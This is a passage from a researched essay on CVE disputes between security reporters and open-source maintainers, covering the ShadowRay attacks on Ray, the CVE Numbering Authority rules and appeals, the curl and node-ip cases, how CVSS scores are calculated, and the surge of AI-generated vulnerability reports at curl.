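Anyscale had told users to isolate Ray, and an attacker could not have reached a properly isolated cluster directly from the internet. But according to Oligo, Ray's own guide to deploying on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, encouraged people to expose the dashboard. Oligo also consulted industry experts who did not know that the dashboard included a Jobs API. Users could easily have missed the warning or received conflicting advice. Anyscale's hosted version did have authentication, which suggests that the company saw some value in it when it ran the clusters itself.

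In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz discovered a second campaign by different attackers, which they thought might have started in September 2024 (*ShadowRay 2.0*, 2025). The attackers submitted a job through an open dashboard and used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in the cluster. They used only about 60% of the available processing power so that the owners would be less likely to notice. On 5 November, GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the account they were using to distribute the program, but within five days they had set up again on GitHub.

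By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were honeypots, decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers, so fewer real systems were in danger.

This growth raises problems for both sides' arguments. Anyscale's advice had been public throughout, and many users were evidently not following it. But the CVE record had also been public for almost two years, and the major databases now listed it. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed". They also point out that users had no fixed version to install, so an alert could only have prompted them to check their network settings.

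The Ray case is therefore good evidence that a clear, consistent threat model can still be a poor description of what users do. It is weaker evidence against the DISPUTED mark, because blaming the mark for the break-ins would require showing that the victims relied on scanners that skipped the record and that they would have acted on a warning. The case is also of little use for understanding volunteers, because Anyscale had paid staff and still took two years to add authentication.

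Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, could require a secret token from anyone using a cluster, but users had to turn this on themselves. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), Anyscale's announcement of the feature, described it as "a missing layer" in Ray's security.

The next day the security company VulnCheck, which is a CNA, published a new CVE record about that default setting. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gave the setting a severity score of 9.3 and credited the finding to Jonathan Leitschuh. According to the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), VulnCheck rejected the record five days later, on 2 December, at MITRE's request, because the setting was not a vulnerability under Anyscale's security model. A week later a second reason was added, that the record conflicted with the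 one from 2023. The 2023 record is still in force, although Anyscale objects to it on the basis of the same security model.

Anyscale did accept a different flaw, which affected developers who ran Ray on their own laptops, even if they had never put it on the public internet. If a developer opened a malicious web page in Firefox or Safari, the page could get past Ray's check on browser requests and run commands on the laptop. This time, users could find a fix through the public record. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, and in August 2026 CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to act (Saglam, 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*).

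According to its documentation, Ray enables authentication by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. The second change could help careless users more than the warning or the CVE record did, because it protects people who have read neither.

### What reporters earn and what they risk

Researchers have their own interests, though money is not always the main one. In a random sample of 1,000 bug-bounty reports, Ayala and colleagues found an average reward of $56.67 for reports with a CVE and $54.89 for those without, a difference too small to be a reason to insist on a CVE.

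Reputation is a better reason to want a flaw on the public record. *Never Emitted* (Syed, 2026) describes public credit as the standard reward for researchers who are not paid. For people who do not work for a university or company, the CVE record is often the only lasting proof of what they found. CVEs are also easy to list on a CV, where an employer can count them in a minute but would need much longer to find out whether they mattered.

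Many CVE records do not credit anyone. Syed collected 309 GitHub advisories that credited at least one person or organisation, and retrieved the CVE records for 303 of them. GitHub had assigned 238 of these records, and none of the 238 included credits, although GitHub displayed the names on its own website. All 238 included a severity score and a type of weakness, which are also optional. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports the Erlang programming language, used a free tool to include credits in all 18 of its records.

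Syed had chosen only advisories that credited someone, so this sample could not show how often CVE records include credits. To measure that, Syed checked all 4,889 records published between 1 June and 14 August 2026, excluding rejected ones, and found credits in 47%. GitHub included credits in none of its 570 records, and Microsoft in none of its 438. VulDB, the CNA behind the questionable dnsmasq and Kamailio records, included them in 290 of 291, so a CNA can credit people consistently and still publish questionable records.

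Names credited in a CVE record can still be lost later. The NVD has no field for them, and none of the 43 credited records that Syed traced there kept the names. GitHub treats credit as an optional step and may never have extended its export software to include it, and Syed does not claim that GitHub leaves people out on purpose. But a request to add names to another of GitHub's exports had been open since January 2023.

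The study does not measure whether missing credit has lost anyone a job or discouraged anyone from reporting flaws. But missing credit can inconvenience maintainers. Stenberg never found out who had filed the false curl record, so he could not ask them why. MITRE, which refused to withdraw that record, credited nobody in the 86 records it published during Syed's census.

Reporters can also face legal threats. The risk is fairly low for someone who tests open-source code on their own computer, because the licence lets anyone run and study it. It rises when they examine other people's systems, for example to see whether attackers have broken into a Ray cluster. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime and allows victims to sue for damages. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but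 companies can still sue or threaten to sue.

A report may also make a researcher unpopular. *OpenCode User Hit with Hostile Backlash After Reporting Free AI Loophole* (Gooding, 2026) describes how a user of OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a language model write and run code, reported a loophole that gave people free use of AI. The user then faced harassment and a bitter argument in a GitHub thread that was later deleted. People who benefit from such a loophole lose that benefit when it closes, and they can see from a public report whom to blame. This was a single incident, and it concerned free usage, not a danger like the one to Ray's users. Still, researchers who want credit have to put their names to their reports, which makes them easier to harass.

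Maintainers reply that the rewards encourage people to file reports whether or not the flaws matter. A researcher can get the CVE, the credit and perhaps a bounty without helping to fix anything. Johansson made this point with the joke about CVEs and CVs. One maintainer in the study by Ayala and colleagues asked a reporter, "What have you learned after reporting this vulnerability? Just earn the bounty?"

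The payment figures support the maintainers' position. Rewards for fixing a flaw averaged $4.95 when the report had a CVE and $9.18 when it did not, so finding a flaw paid between six and eleven times as much as fixing one. Anyone responding to these incentives would look for more flaws and leave the repairs to others.

But a report can be correct even when the reporter has something to gain. Oligo had a product to sell, and attackers were in fact mining cryptocurrency on Ray clusters. Maintainers also have an incentive to decide that a flaw does not need a CVE, because a CVE brings them extra work and public scrutiny. It would help if the people who repair flaws shared in the rewards for finding them. A CVE record can already credit whoever developed the fix, and doing so would cost nothing and give volunteers some public recognition.

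## Who decides whether a bug is a vulnerability

When a reporter and a maintainer disagree about whether a bug should get a CVE, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) decides. About 500 organisations are CNAs. They all follow the same rules, but the rules leave them a lot of room for judgement, and the losing side can appeal.

### What the rules count as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability and give CNAs guidance on particular cases. A CNA should look for a security impact, such as an attacker gaining access they did not have before. Neither flooding a server with traffic nor physical access to a memory chip should count by itself. In these rules, "should" means a recommendation, so a CNA can depart from most of this guidance.

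If the maker of a product decides that it has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but no such rule applies when the maker decides that it doesn't. This makes some sense because a company rarely has a reason to invent a flaw in its own product and may have a reason to deny one. But it means that a volunteer who rejects a report because it is wrong gets no more deference than a company that rejects one to protect its reputation.

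Default settings are particularly hard to judge. In its previous rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025), the CVE Program told CNAs that they should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. Now CNAs should also consider the documentation, what people generally know about the product and how they commonly use it. A default should count if it is surprising or lets an attacker in directly, but a CNA may decide not to count one that is widely known and consistently documented. These tests can conflict, as they would for Ray, whose developer documented the missing authentication that attackers later exploited.

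If a CNA still cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should "err on the side of assignment", so that people have a common name for the problem while they discuss it. This rule suits the catalogue's original purpose, but not the scanners and patching deadlines that now depend on the catalogue.

### Who decides first and who decides last

Under the rules, the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope best fits the flaw has a right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public, the CNA has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or does not answer, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must get another CNA to assign an identifier within a further 72 hours.

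According to the January minutes of the CVE Board (2026), which oversees the programme, the 72 hours allowed for assignment are meant to start only after somebody has determined that the flaw is a vulnerability. Members acknowledged that the rule's wording could easily mislead people.

If the flaw is not yet public, the next step depends on why the CNA refused. If the CNA says there is no vulnerability, the reporter has to open a formal dispute. If it accepts that the vulnerability exists but declines to assign it a CVE ID, another CNA with a suitable scope may assign one without a dispute. A project that wants to avoid a CVE is therefore better off denying that the vulnerability exists than calling it too small to matter.

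The CVE Program (2022) set out the appeal procedure in its first dispute policy. The objector sends their reasons to the CNA, which has three business days to acknowledge them and five more to decide. The CNA can take longer, but if the extension exceeds 15 business days, the objector may go to the Root. Further appeals go to a Top-Level Root and then to the Council of Roots, which chooses its cases. The Council's decisions are final, and if it declines a case, the Top-Level Root's decision stands. A second version of the policy took effect on 2 July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*.

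MITRE is the CVE programme's secretariat, hears appeals as a Top-Level Root, and assigns identifiers as a CNA of last resort. A maintainer who objects to a record that MITRE assigned may therefore end up appealing to MITRE.

### What a project gains by becoming a CNA

A project that becomes a CNA can judge reports about its own software first. It also writes the CVE records it issues and usually decides when to publish them. Under the 2022 policy, a CNA of last resort had to consult the project before assigning an identifier for its software. These powers and the consultation rule would have prevented the surprises that curl and PostgreSQL had in August 2023.

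A CNA cannot veto a CVE. Under the policy for products that their makers no longer support, makers may refuse first, but they "cannot stop the assignment of a CVE ID" if the CVE Program considers one appropriate. MITRE can also assign an identifier for a supported product after a valid dispute over the CNA's refusal. MITRE describes this as common for CNAs with a "bug bar", which assign identifiers only to vulnerabilities above a certain level of risk.

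The January minutes of the CVE Board describe one such case without naming the parties. A company that was a CNA for its own products had decided that a report did not describe a vulnerability. A second CNA sided with the researcher, raised a dispute with MITRE, and eventually published the record itself.

Stenberg, who posts as bagder, discussed the problem with other maintainers after a reporter appealed against one of curl's decisions. He still recommended becoming a CNA, which is free and, in his experience, adds little work. An OpenVPN developer was less enthusiastic, saying that reporters had gone directly to MITRE and obtained CVEs for reports that OpenVPN had rejected. In one case, the supposed flaw was that a user had switched on a management interface, exposed it to the internet and left it without a password. The developer also found a CNA's administrative work boring. Another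 participant suggested that a project could become a CNA and leave the record-keeping to Red Hat or GitHub, which might suit a project with only one maintainer.

### curl's leading-dot case

The appeal against curl concerned a hostname that began with a dot. When curl connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate that lists the names it may use. In a wildcard certificate for `*.example.com`, the asterisk stands for a word, so the certificate covers names such as `www.example.com`. It should not cover `.example.com`, which has nothing in place of the asterisk, but one of curl's functions accepted it.

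As Stenberg explains in *a CVE dispute*, an attacker could exploit this only if several conditions held at once:

1. curl had to receive a name with a leading dot. A user could type one, or a malicious server could redirect curl to one if the application followed redirects.
2. The computer had to find an address for that name. The internet's naming system, DNS, does not allow such names, so somebody had to put the name in the computer's own hosts file or use another way of looking up names.
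3. The address had to lead to a server run by the attacker, with a wildcard certificate that matched the rest of the name.
4. That copy of curl had to use Schannel or a member of the OpenSSL family for encryption, because curl called the faulty function when it used those libraries.

If all four conditions held, curl would trust the attacker's server and accept malicious data from it. The second was the main obstacle, since someone who can edit a computer's hosts file usually has considerable power over that computer already. The third limited the damage, because anyone who held such a certificate could already impersonate `www.example.com`, and the bug let them impersonate only one more name, which hardly anybody uses.

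curl fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and added tests for it. Only then did the team finish discussing whether it deserved a CVE. The lowest of curl's four official grades is LOW, but for a few bugs the team informally uses "lower than LOW", meaning that the risk is so small that probably no user will ever encounter it. It gave the leading-dot bug this grade and did not assign a CVE.

Stenberg's main argument for withholding a CVE in such cases is that every CVE creates work for people outside the project. He estimates that curl's library has around thirty billion installations. Many security teams respond to each new curl CVE, and some then patch and release software of their own. If a CVE required just one minute of work for every million installations, the total would be 500 hours. curl's maintainers do almost none of this work and could easily ignore it, but Stenberg thinks that would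 be irresponsible.

This is a good argument against issuing CVEs for bugs that nobody can exploit. It is weaker when a few people might be exposed, because they would lose their warning to save everyone else time. Stenberg acknowledges that the team does not know how people use curl, and says names with a leading dot might plausibly occur only in controlled internal networks. The current rules do not list these costs among the reasons to withhold an identifier. They tell CNAs to consider cost when updating an existing record, but recommend a CVE whenever people outside the project need to assess the risk or take action.

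The appeal reached curl on 10 February 2026. It was the first since the project had become a CNA, and curl had published 57 vulnerabilities in that time. Stenberg sent MITRE the team's reasoning and a link to the public discussion. MITRE asked for the reasoning again on 28 May and 15 June, and each time curl sent essentially the same answer. Stenberg commented, apparently sarcastically, that this "seems like a great system."

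MITRE ruled on 24 June, 134 days after the appeal reached curl. It agreed with curl that the bug was not a vulnerability, because an attack "requires a local attacker with privileges present", and it called the decision final.

MITRE's ruling only weakly supports Stenberg's argument about costs. MITRE accepted that the bug was not a vulnerability, but did not address whether a project may withhold a CVE from a real vulnerability with negligible impact. Stenberg's phrase "lower than LOW" sounds more like a description of a negligible vulnerability, and so resembles the bug bars (minimum severity thresholds) that MITRE says it commonly overrides. curl was probably wise to argue in its answer that an attacker would need privileged local access.

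### Removing a record that already exists

curl had a harder time two years earlier, when it was trying to remove a CVE. In late December 2023, a few weeks before curl became a CNA, somebody anonymously obtained CVE-2023-52071 from MITRE. The record became public on 30 January 2024. Stenberg considered the claim obviously wrong and asked for the record to be rejected.

MITRE replied through Red Hat, curl's Root, that it thought the bug deserved a CVE. It also worried that if curl took over the record and rejected it, the reporter would probably dispute the rejection and confuse the public. It preferred to mark the record DISPUTED. Stenberg objected that this presented a false claim as a difference of opinion, and that nobody had made the reporter explain how the bug could be a vulnerability. He also challenged the policy through Red Hat. By 23 February, MITRE had rejected the record without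 telling him.

In both cases curl contested a claim about its own software. In 2024 it had to persuade MITRE to withdraw an existing record, whereas in 2026 the reporter had to persuade MITRE to create one. The 2022 dispute policy favours the side that wants an existing record kept, because it recommends marking the record DISPUTED, rather than withdrawing it, when the evidence cannot settle which side is right.

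In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley counted how often disputes end in rejection. His figures are from 7 January 2026.

| Year in the identifier | CVE records | Still marked DISPUTED | Rejected after being marked DISPUTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 |

Over the three years, about 0.4% of records were marked DISPUTED, and a quarter of those were later rejected. Most of the rejections were in 2024, and Beardsley does not explain why. He suggests that disputes may be rare because most records are sound, or because the procedure is so tiresome that only very annoyed people use it. Stenberg's experience fits the second explanation, but he is one unusually persistent maintainer. The figures also leave out people who never learned about a record, and cases like the leading-dot bug,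 where a CNA refused to create a record.

The CVE Board has discussed what to do with records that stay disputed forever. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision. Others preferred the current policy, which shows both positions on the record and leaves readers to judge.

### The Linux kernel's opposite policy

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, also control their own CVEs, but they assign one to any bug fix they think might be relevant to security. The kernel documentation describes this as "overly cautious", but gives the reason that the kernel runs at such a low level that "almost any bug might be exploitable", often in ways nobody has noticed by the time the fix is ready. A participant in the discussion with Stenberg said the kernel was giving out 13 CVEs a day. That would be about 4,700 a year, while curl published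 57 in roughly two and a half years.

The kernel has far more code than curl, so comparing the raw numbers is unfair, but the two policies also divide the work differently. The kernel team avoids having to prove that each bug is harmless, and its users have to find out which of several thousand CVEs affect them. curl's team spends days investigating one unlikely bug to spare its users that work. If curl's team judges wrongly, someone may miss a necessary warning, while a mistaken CVE from the kernel team wastes time at many organisations.

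The kernel's policy is easier to defend given what is known when a fix comes out. Its developers often cannot know who will run the code or what an attacker might combine it with, and the rules favour assigning a CVE in cases of doubt. curl's developers can rule out more bugs because its threat model is narrower. But people who compare the security of two programs by counting CVEs are mostly measuring these policies, and the count makes a careful project like the kernel look very insecure.

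### node-ip and the careless caller

The curl and kernel teams can at least describe what their own software does, but the maintainer of a small library may be held responsible for what other people's programs do with it.

Fedor Indutny maintained node-ip, a library for handling IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network. It had more than 16 million downloads a week. Its `isPublic()` function checks whether an address belongs to the public internet. The address 127.0.0.1 always means "this computer", so it isn't public, but it can also be written in other forms, such as `0x7F.1`. The function wrongly classified that form as public.

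This can be dangerous in a program that fetches web pages for strangers and uses `isPublic()` to block requests for pages on the owner's private network. In an attack called server-side request forgery, someone submits `0x7F.1`, the check passes, and the program fetches something from its own machine that outsiders should never see. GitHub's advisory, copied in Vulners' *OSV:GHSA-78XJ-CGH5-2H22*, limits the danger to programs that pass user input to `isPublic()` and use it to protect sensitive code.

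Indutny thought that programs rarely did this, because addresses usually come from the operating system. Nobody had consulted him before the CVE record appeared in February 2024 with a score of 9.8. Users began writing to him because npm, the standard tool for installing JavaScript packages, was warning them about his library. In late June he archived the repository, which made it read-only. *node-ip Maintainer Restores GitHub Repo After Archiving Due to Overblown CVE Rating* (Gooding, 2024) describes how GitHub then kept its advisory but reduced the severity rating to low. GitHub also advised him to turn on private reporting so that he would hear about flaws before his users did. He restored the repository about a week after archiving it.

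Some of those users disagreed with him. According to JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026), people in the GitHub discussion described ways the bug could cause harm, and others gave examples of software that would be exposed without a patch. JFrog, which sells security scanning, does not report an attack on any of this software. But even one real program that used the function as a guard would show that the danger was more than theoretical.

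The first fix was also incomplete. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Ip package* (2024) describes a second CVE, in which version 2.0.1, one of the two versions meant to fix the bug, still treated `127.1` and several other forms as public. So the reporter had found a real bug, but Indutny was right that a score of 9.8 overstated its severity for most of his users, many of whom probably never called the function.

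### How a bug gets a score of 9.8

The node-ip record still has a score of 9.8 in OSV's *CVE-2023-42282* (2024), last modified in October 2026. The score follows from eight answers under version 3.1 of CVSS. Three of them describe the harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each answer has a fixed weight: 0 for no harm, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The formula combines them as follows:

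Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

If a bug's impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all rated high and its scope is unchanged, its CVSS v3 impact score is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.873. Four other ratings describe how easy the attack is: where the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it needs (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI).

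Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The remaining answer, scope, is whether the attack can harm anything beyond the flawed component. If it cannot, the score is impact plus exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. In the table, every row has the worst possible harm, and the second and third rows each change one answer from the first.

| Attack | Exploitability | Plus impact | Score |
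|---|---|---|---|
| Over the network, simple, no account, no user action | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 |
| The same, but a user must act | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 |
| The same as the first, but the attacker must be local | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.515 | 8.388 | 8.4 |

Rating an attack as harder to carry out lowers the score only a little. An analyst who accepted Indutny's argument might rate the node-ip attack as complex, but that alone would only reduce the score from 9.8 to 8.1. To reach the low band, which ends at 3.9, the analyst would also have to rate the harm as lower. Rating it as one limited effect, for example, would give 3.7. None of the eight questions is about how many programs use the library in the dangerous way.

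*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares how organisations answered these questions for 44,180 CVEs that both a CNA and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had scored by January 2025. At 194 of the 266 CNAs (73%), the median record differed from the NVD's on at least one of the eight answers. The final scores differed in 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 records that the researchers analysed further.

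Those figures cover only CVEs that the NVD chose to score itself, so they may exaggerate disagreement across the whole catalogue. When the researchers included records with only a CNA's score and counted them as agreement, the disagreement rate fell from 73% to 48%. By the same measure, it was 16% for records from February 2025 to March 2026. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions may have reduced disagreement, but the rate would also fall if the NVD scored fewer records.

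When scores differed, software companies tended to score flaws higher relative to the NVD than other CNAs did, by about 1.2 points, and researchers tended to score them lower, by about 1.1. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies played flaws down and researchers exaggerated them, which suggests that disagreement over severity involves more than self-interest. The statistical model explained only about 12% of the variation, so it is weak evidence about any particular company.

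After talking to the NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts, Zhang and colleagues identified eight causes of differing scores. Some were mistakes, and others were vague descriptions, for which the NVD assumes the worst case. A CNA may also know facts that it never published. In other cases both scores were correct because they described different situations. For example, a version of Linux might turn on an extra protection by default, which makes a flaw harder to exploit there than in the original software.

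The researchers also asked two analysts who had exploited a flaw in runC, a program for running software in isolated containers, to score that flaw. The analysts disagreed with all the official scores on what privileges an attacker needed. They rated the required privileges as high, because the attack required full control inside the container, while Red Hat, Ubuntu's maker Canonical and the NVD had chosen none and SUSE had chosen low.

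### Code, promises or use

Sometimes nobody is in a position to dispute a record. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often manage digital money, may have anonymous authors and may be impossible to change once they are running. In 2018 a company filed 401 CVE requests for such contracts, apparently after searching for suspicious snippets of code with a script. di Angelo and Salzer (2026), in *Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database*, report that MITRE assigned about 500 identifiers for smart contracts that year. The CVE Board then debated whether they belonged in the catalogue. Some argued that they failed several of the criteria, but the discussion ended in favour of accepting them, without a formal vote.

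di Angelo and Salzer matched 497 records to contracts on a blockchain and marked six of them as refuted. In one kind of error, the supposedly vulnerable function had been commented out, so the contract could not run it. The researchers did not test the other claims, so six is a minimum. No later year brought more than 11 submissions about smart contracts, which suggests that one company's script did more to put them in the catalogue than any general demand for warnings.

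The Board first discussed smart contracts in 2016, after an attack on an investment fund called the DAO. One question was whether to judge a contract by the letter of its code or by its spirit. If the code is the whole agreement, whatever it allows is permitted, and it can't have a vulnerability. To call something a flaw, you need some idea of what the program was supposed to do. Most disputes between researchers and maintainers are about where that idea should come from.

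The behaviour of the code cannot settle alone whether a bug is a vulnerability, because running a stranger's commands was a disaster in Log4j but is the purpose of Ray. Some people nevertheless treat a vulnerability as a property of the code, which anyone can look for by reading or running the program, and give the maintainer's opinion no more weight than anybody else's. The script behind the 401 requests was based on something like this view, which also explains why reporters feel cheated when a project fixes their bug but denies them a CVE.

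Another answer is that a vulnerability is a bug that breaks a promise the project made. curl takes this approach by listing what it doesn't consider a security issue, and the approach lets volunteers limit their responsibilities. But a project could write its promises so narrowly that no bug would count, and users might not read them. The official definition guards against this by including "implicit" policies. The name of node-ip's `isPublic()` function implied a promise, and the bug broke it, whether or not Indutny meant anyone to rely on the function for security.

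The third answer is that a bug is a vulnerability only in particular uses. This best describes the actual danger, because node-ip's bug matters in a program that checks strangers' addresses but is harmless in one that never calls the function. But no maintainer or CNA can inspect every program, and a single CVE record has to cover them all.

The rules combine all three ideas, which is one reason people can follow them honestly and still disagree. The fairest test for whether a CVE should exist seems to be whether the software broke a promise, including an obvious unwritten one, because outsiders can check that and maintainers can prepare for it. By that test, the node-ip flaw warranted its CVE record. Its urgency depends on how the library is used, so the maintainer and the CNA can only describe the relevant conditions and leave users to check them. GitHub's advisory for node-ip described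 them in one sentence, but a company that sorts its alerts by score could easily have patched the library without anyone reading that sentence.

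## What AI-generated reports have done to volunteer projects

A maintainer has to read and check a report before anyone can argue about whether the bug is a vulnerability, and this can take hours. Writing a convincing report used to take at least as long, which limited how many were sent. Now a language model can produce one from a prompt or two. The effect is easiest to see at curl, which publishes the reports it receives once it has dealt with them, including the worthless ones.

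### How slop ended curl's bug bounty

Maintainers call plausible but worthless AI-generated reports "AI slop". Stenberg first complained about them on 2 January 2024, in a post he links to in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). He also kept a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which begins with a supposedly critical report that the code changes for a serious curl flaw had leaked online.

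In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a slide presentation from October, Stenberg examines a fabricated report about curl. The sender blamed a function that did not exist and included an AI-invented session from gdb, a debugger that lets programmers stop a program and look inside it. The session showed the contents of the processor's registers at the moment of a crash, though curl had not crashed. Register contents are usually good evidence, because a reporter would only have them after triggering the bug.

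A maintainer can't dismiss such a report on sight. They have to look for the function, perhaps in older versions too, and try to make curl crash.

Stenberg lost patience in May 2025 and announced that the team would ask the sender of any suspicious report whether they had used AI, and would ban people who sent slop (*Open source project curl is sick of users submitting AI slop vulnerabilities*, 2025). This didn't help much, and in July he was getting more AI slop than before, as well as more "human slop". *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of valid reports by then at only about 5%, down from roughly one in six. The new rules were easy to get around, since anyone could deny using AI, and a banned sender lost very little.

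AI was also finding real flaws in curl at the time. In October 2025 the team finished working through 809 possible problems listed by two AI-powered tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email, *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, that about 15% were real and the team had fixed them, which amounts to roughly 120 repairs. *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* describes a week with six security reports, of which two were plainly slop and one was a real vulnerability. That vulnerability was the third waiting for the next release, and AI-powered tools had found all three.

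At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved from HackerOne to GitHub's private reporting system. Two weeks later, in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent, though it was too early to say why, and that slop had already turned up in the new inbox. The team disliked GitHub's system, which sent out each report in full by email and gave them no way to publish invalid reports or label them as slop. On 1 March, curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

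### Better reports, and more of them

Reports improved from March onwards. In *High-Quality Chaos* (22 April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem and that the team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI. More of the remaining reports than before identified an ordinary bug. When a reader asked what curl had done to cause this, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

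Reports were also arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects had noticed the same trends, and people from at least 27 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and Python, said yes. He called the poll unscientific, and people with nothing to complain about may not have answered. But GitHub has also noticed an increase. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, describes researchers using its private reporting channel "at record scale".

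By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. According to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), working through them took up almost all of his days. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours, and he was worried about his teammates. He wrote that the team could have ignored the reports, but "we have a conscience".

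If the curl team had ignored AI-generated reports, it could have missed a serious flaw that Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported on 15 September. She found it with the company's new code scanner. If someone used curl to upload data to a malicious server, the server could in some circumstances run its own code on their machine. Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely because many details had to be right, but the team still rated the flaw high, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. It brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October, and fixed 21 other vulnerabilities in the same version.

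Later that month Stenberg objected to people who told him to "ignore the slop". He wrote that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the past few months, and that all of them involved AI to some extent. They were far too long, but typically correct. He called the new problem "high volume, high quality". By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, about as many as in the previous five years combined.

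The AI tools are still poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. On 5 November Anthropic's scanner, which curl had signed up for, sent the project an email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. The team sorted them as follows:

| Verdict of curl's team | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had similarly produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's team agreed with one. The 11% confirmed in November isn't quite comparable with the 16% in April, because the team had started to require more before calling something a low-severity vulnerability.

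Stenberg complains that AI models try sequences of operations and combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, then treat any unexpected result as a security problem. Disputes about threat models are old, but AI-generated reports can now raise them several times a day.

### Why better reports can mean more work

Slop was so demoralising because it increased the time teams spent finding each real vulnerability. If triage takes *t* hours per report and a share *p* of reports describes a real vulnerability, the team reads 1/*p* reports on average for each real find, which takes *t*/*p* hours. At four hours per report, the team spends about 27 hours per real find when 15% of reports are valid and 80 hours when 5% are.

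The total triage load is something else. It equals the number of reports, *N*, times *t*, and the share of valid reports doesn't come into it. Confirmed flaws then need further work, such as a patch and an advisory. If that takes *f* hours per flaw, the total is:

Total hours = *N* × (*t* + *p* × *f*)

The table applies this formula to curl. The report counts are rough estimates based on Stenberg's comparisons between years and a rate of one report a day in spring 2026. The four hours of triage and ten hours of further work are assumptions chosen only to show how the formula works.

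| Period | Reports in 100 days | Share confirmed | Triage hours per real find | Total triage hours | Total with further work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 22 | 15% | 27 | 88 | 121 |
| Mid-2025 | 50 | 5% | 80 | 200 | 225 |
| Spring 2026 | 100 | 16% | 25 | 400 | 560 |

By spring 2026, maintainers did slightly less triage for each real vulnerability than in 2024, but their total triage work was more than four times as great. It was also more than double the total when low-quality AI-generated reports were at their peak.

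The true increase was probably larger, because triage time varies by report. A maintainer can stop once they find that a function cited in the report doesn't exist, but a detailed and mostly correct report takes longer to judge. Stenberg says that each report takes hours to days and that better ones take more time, although the fix is usually quick. The table also leaves out ordinary bugs, which made up about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports for much of 2026 and also have to be fixed.

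Time spent on curl's vulnerability reports was more useful in 2026 than in mid-2025, when most of the work went into proving that nothing was wrong. Well over half of the 2026 reports led to some improvement in curl, which made it safer for users. But the same few people had to do all the extra work.

Finding problems has become so cheap that people can produce more reports than anyone could check. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. A security engineer spending half an hour on each would need 1,780 hours to review them, which the company priced at $128,000. Checking the findings would cost about 400 times as much as producing them, not including the cost of fixing any problems.

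### What happened in 101 other projects' bug reports

curl is one project with an unusually well-documented inbox. For a broader picture, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, filed between January 2024 and September 2026. They started with the most popular GitHub projects in eight programming languages, kept those with between 500 and 4,000 issues in the period, drew 100 at random and added the Linux kernel. A language model read each report and the discussion under it, and recorded how the reporter had used AI and what the maintainers had decided. A second model repeated the work, and three people settled the cases where the two disagreed.

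The study covered public bug reports of every kind, but not private vulnerability reports, the kind that overwhelmed curl. Few small volunteer projects would have qualified for inclusion.

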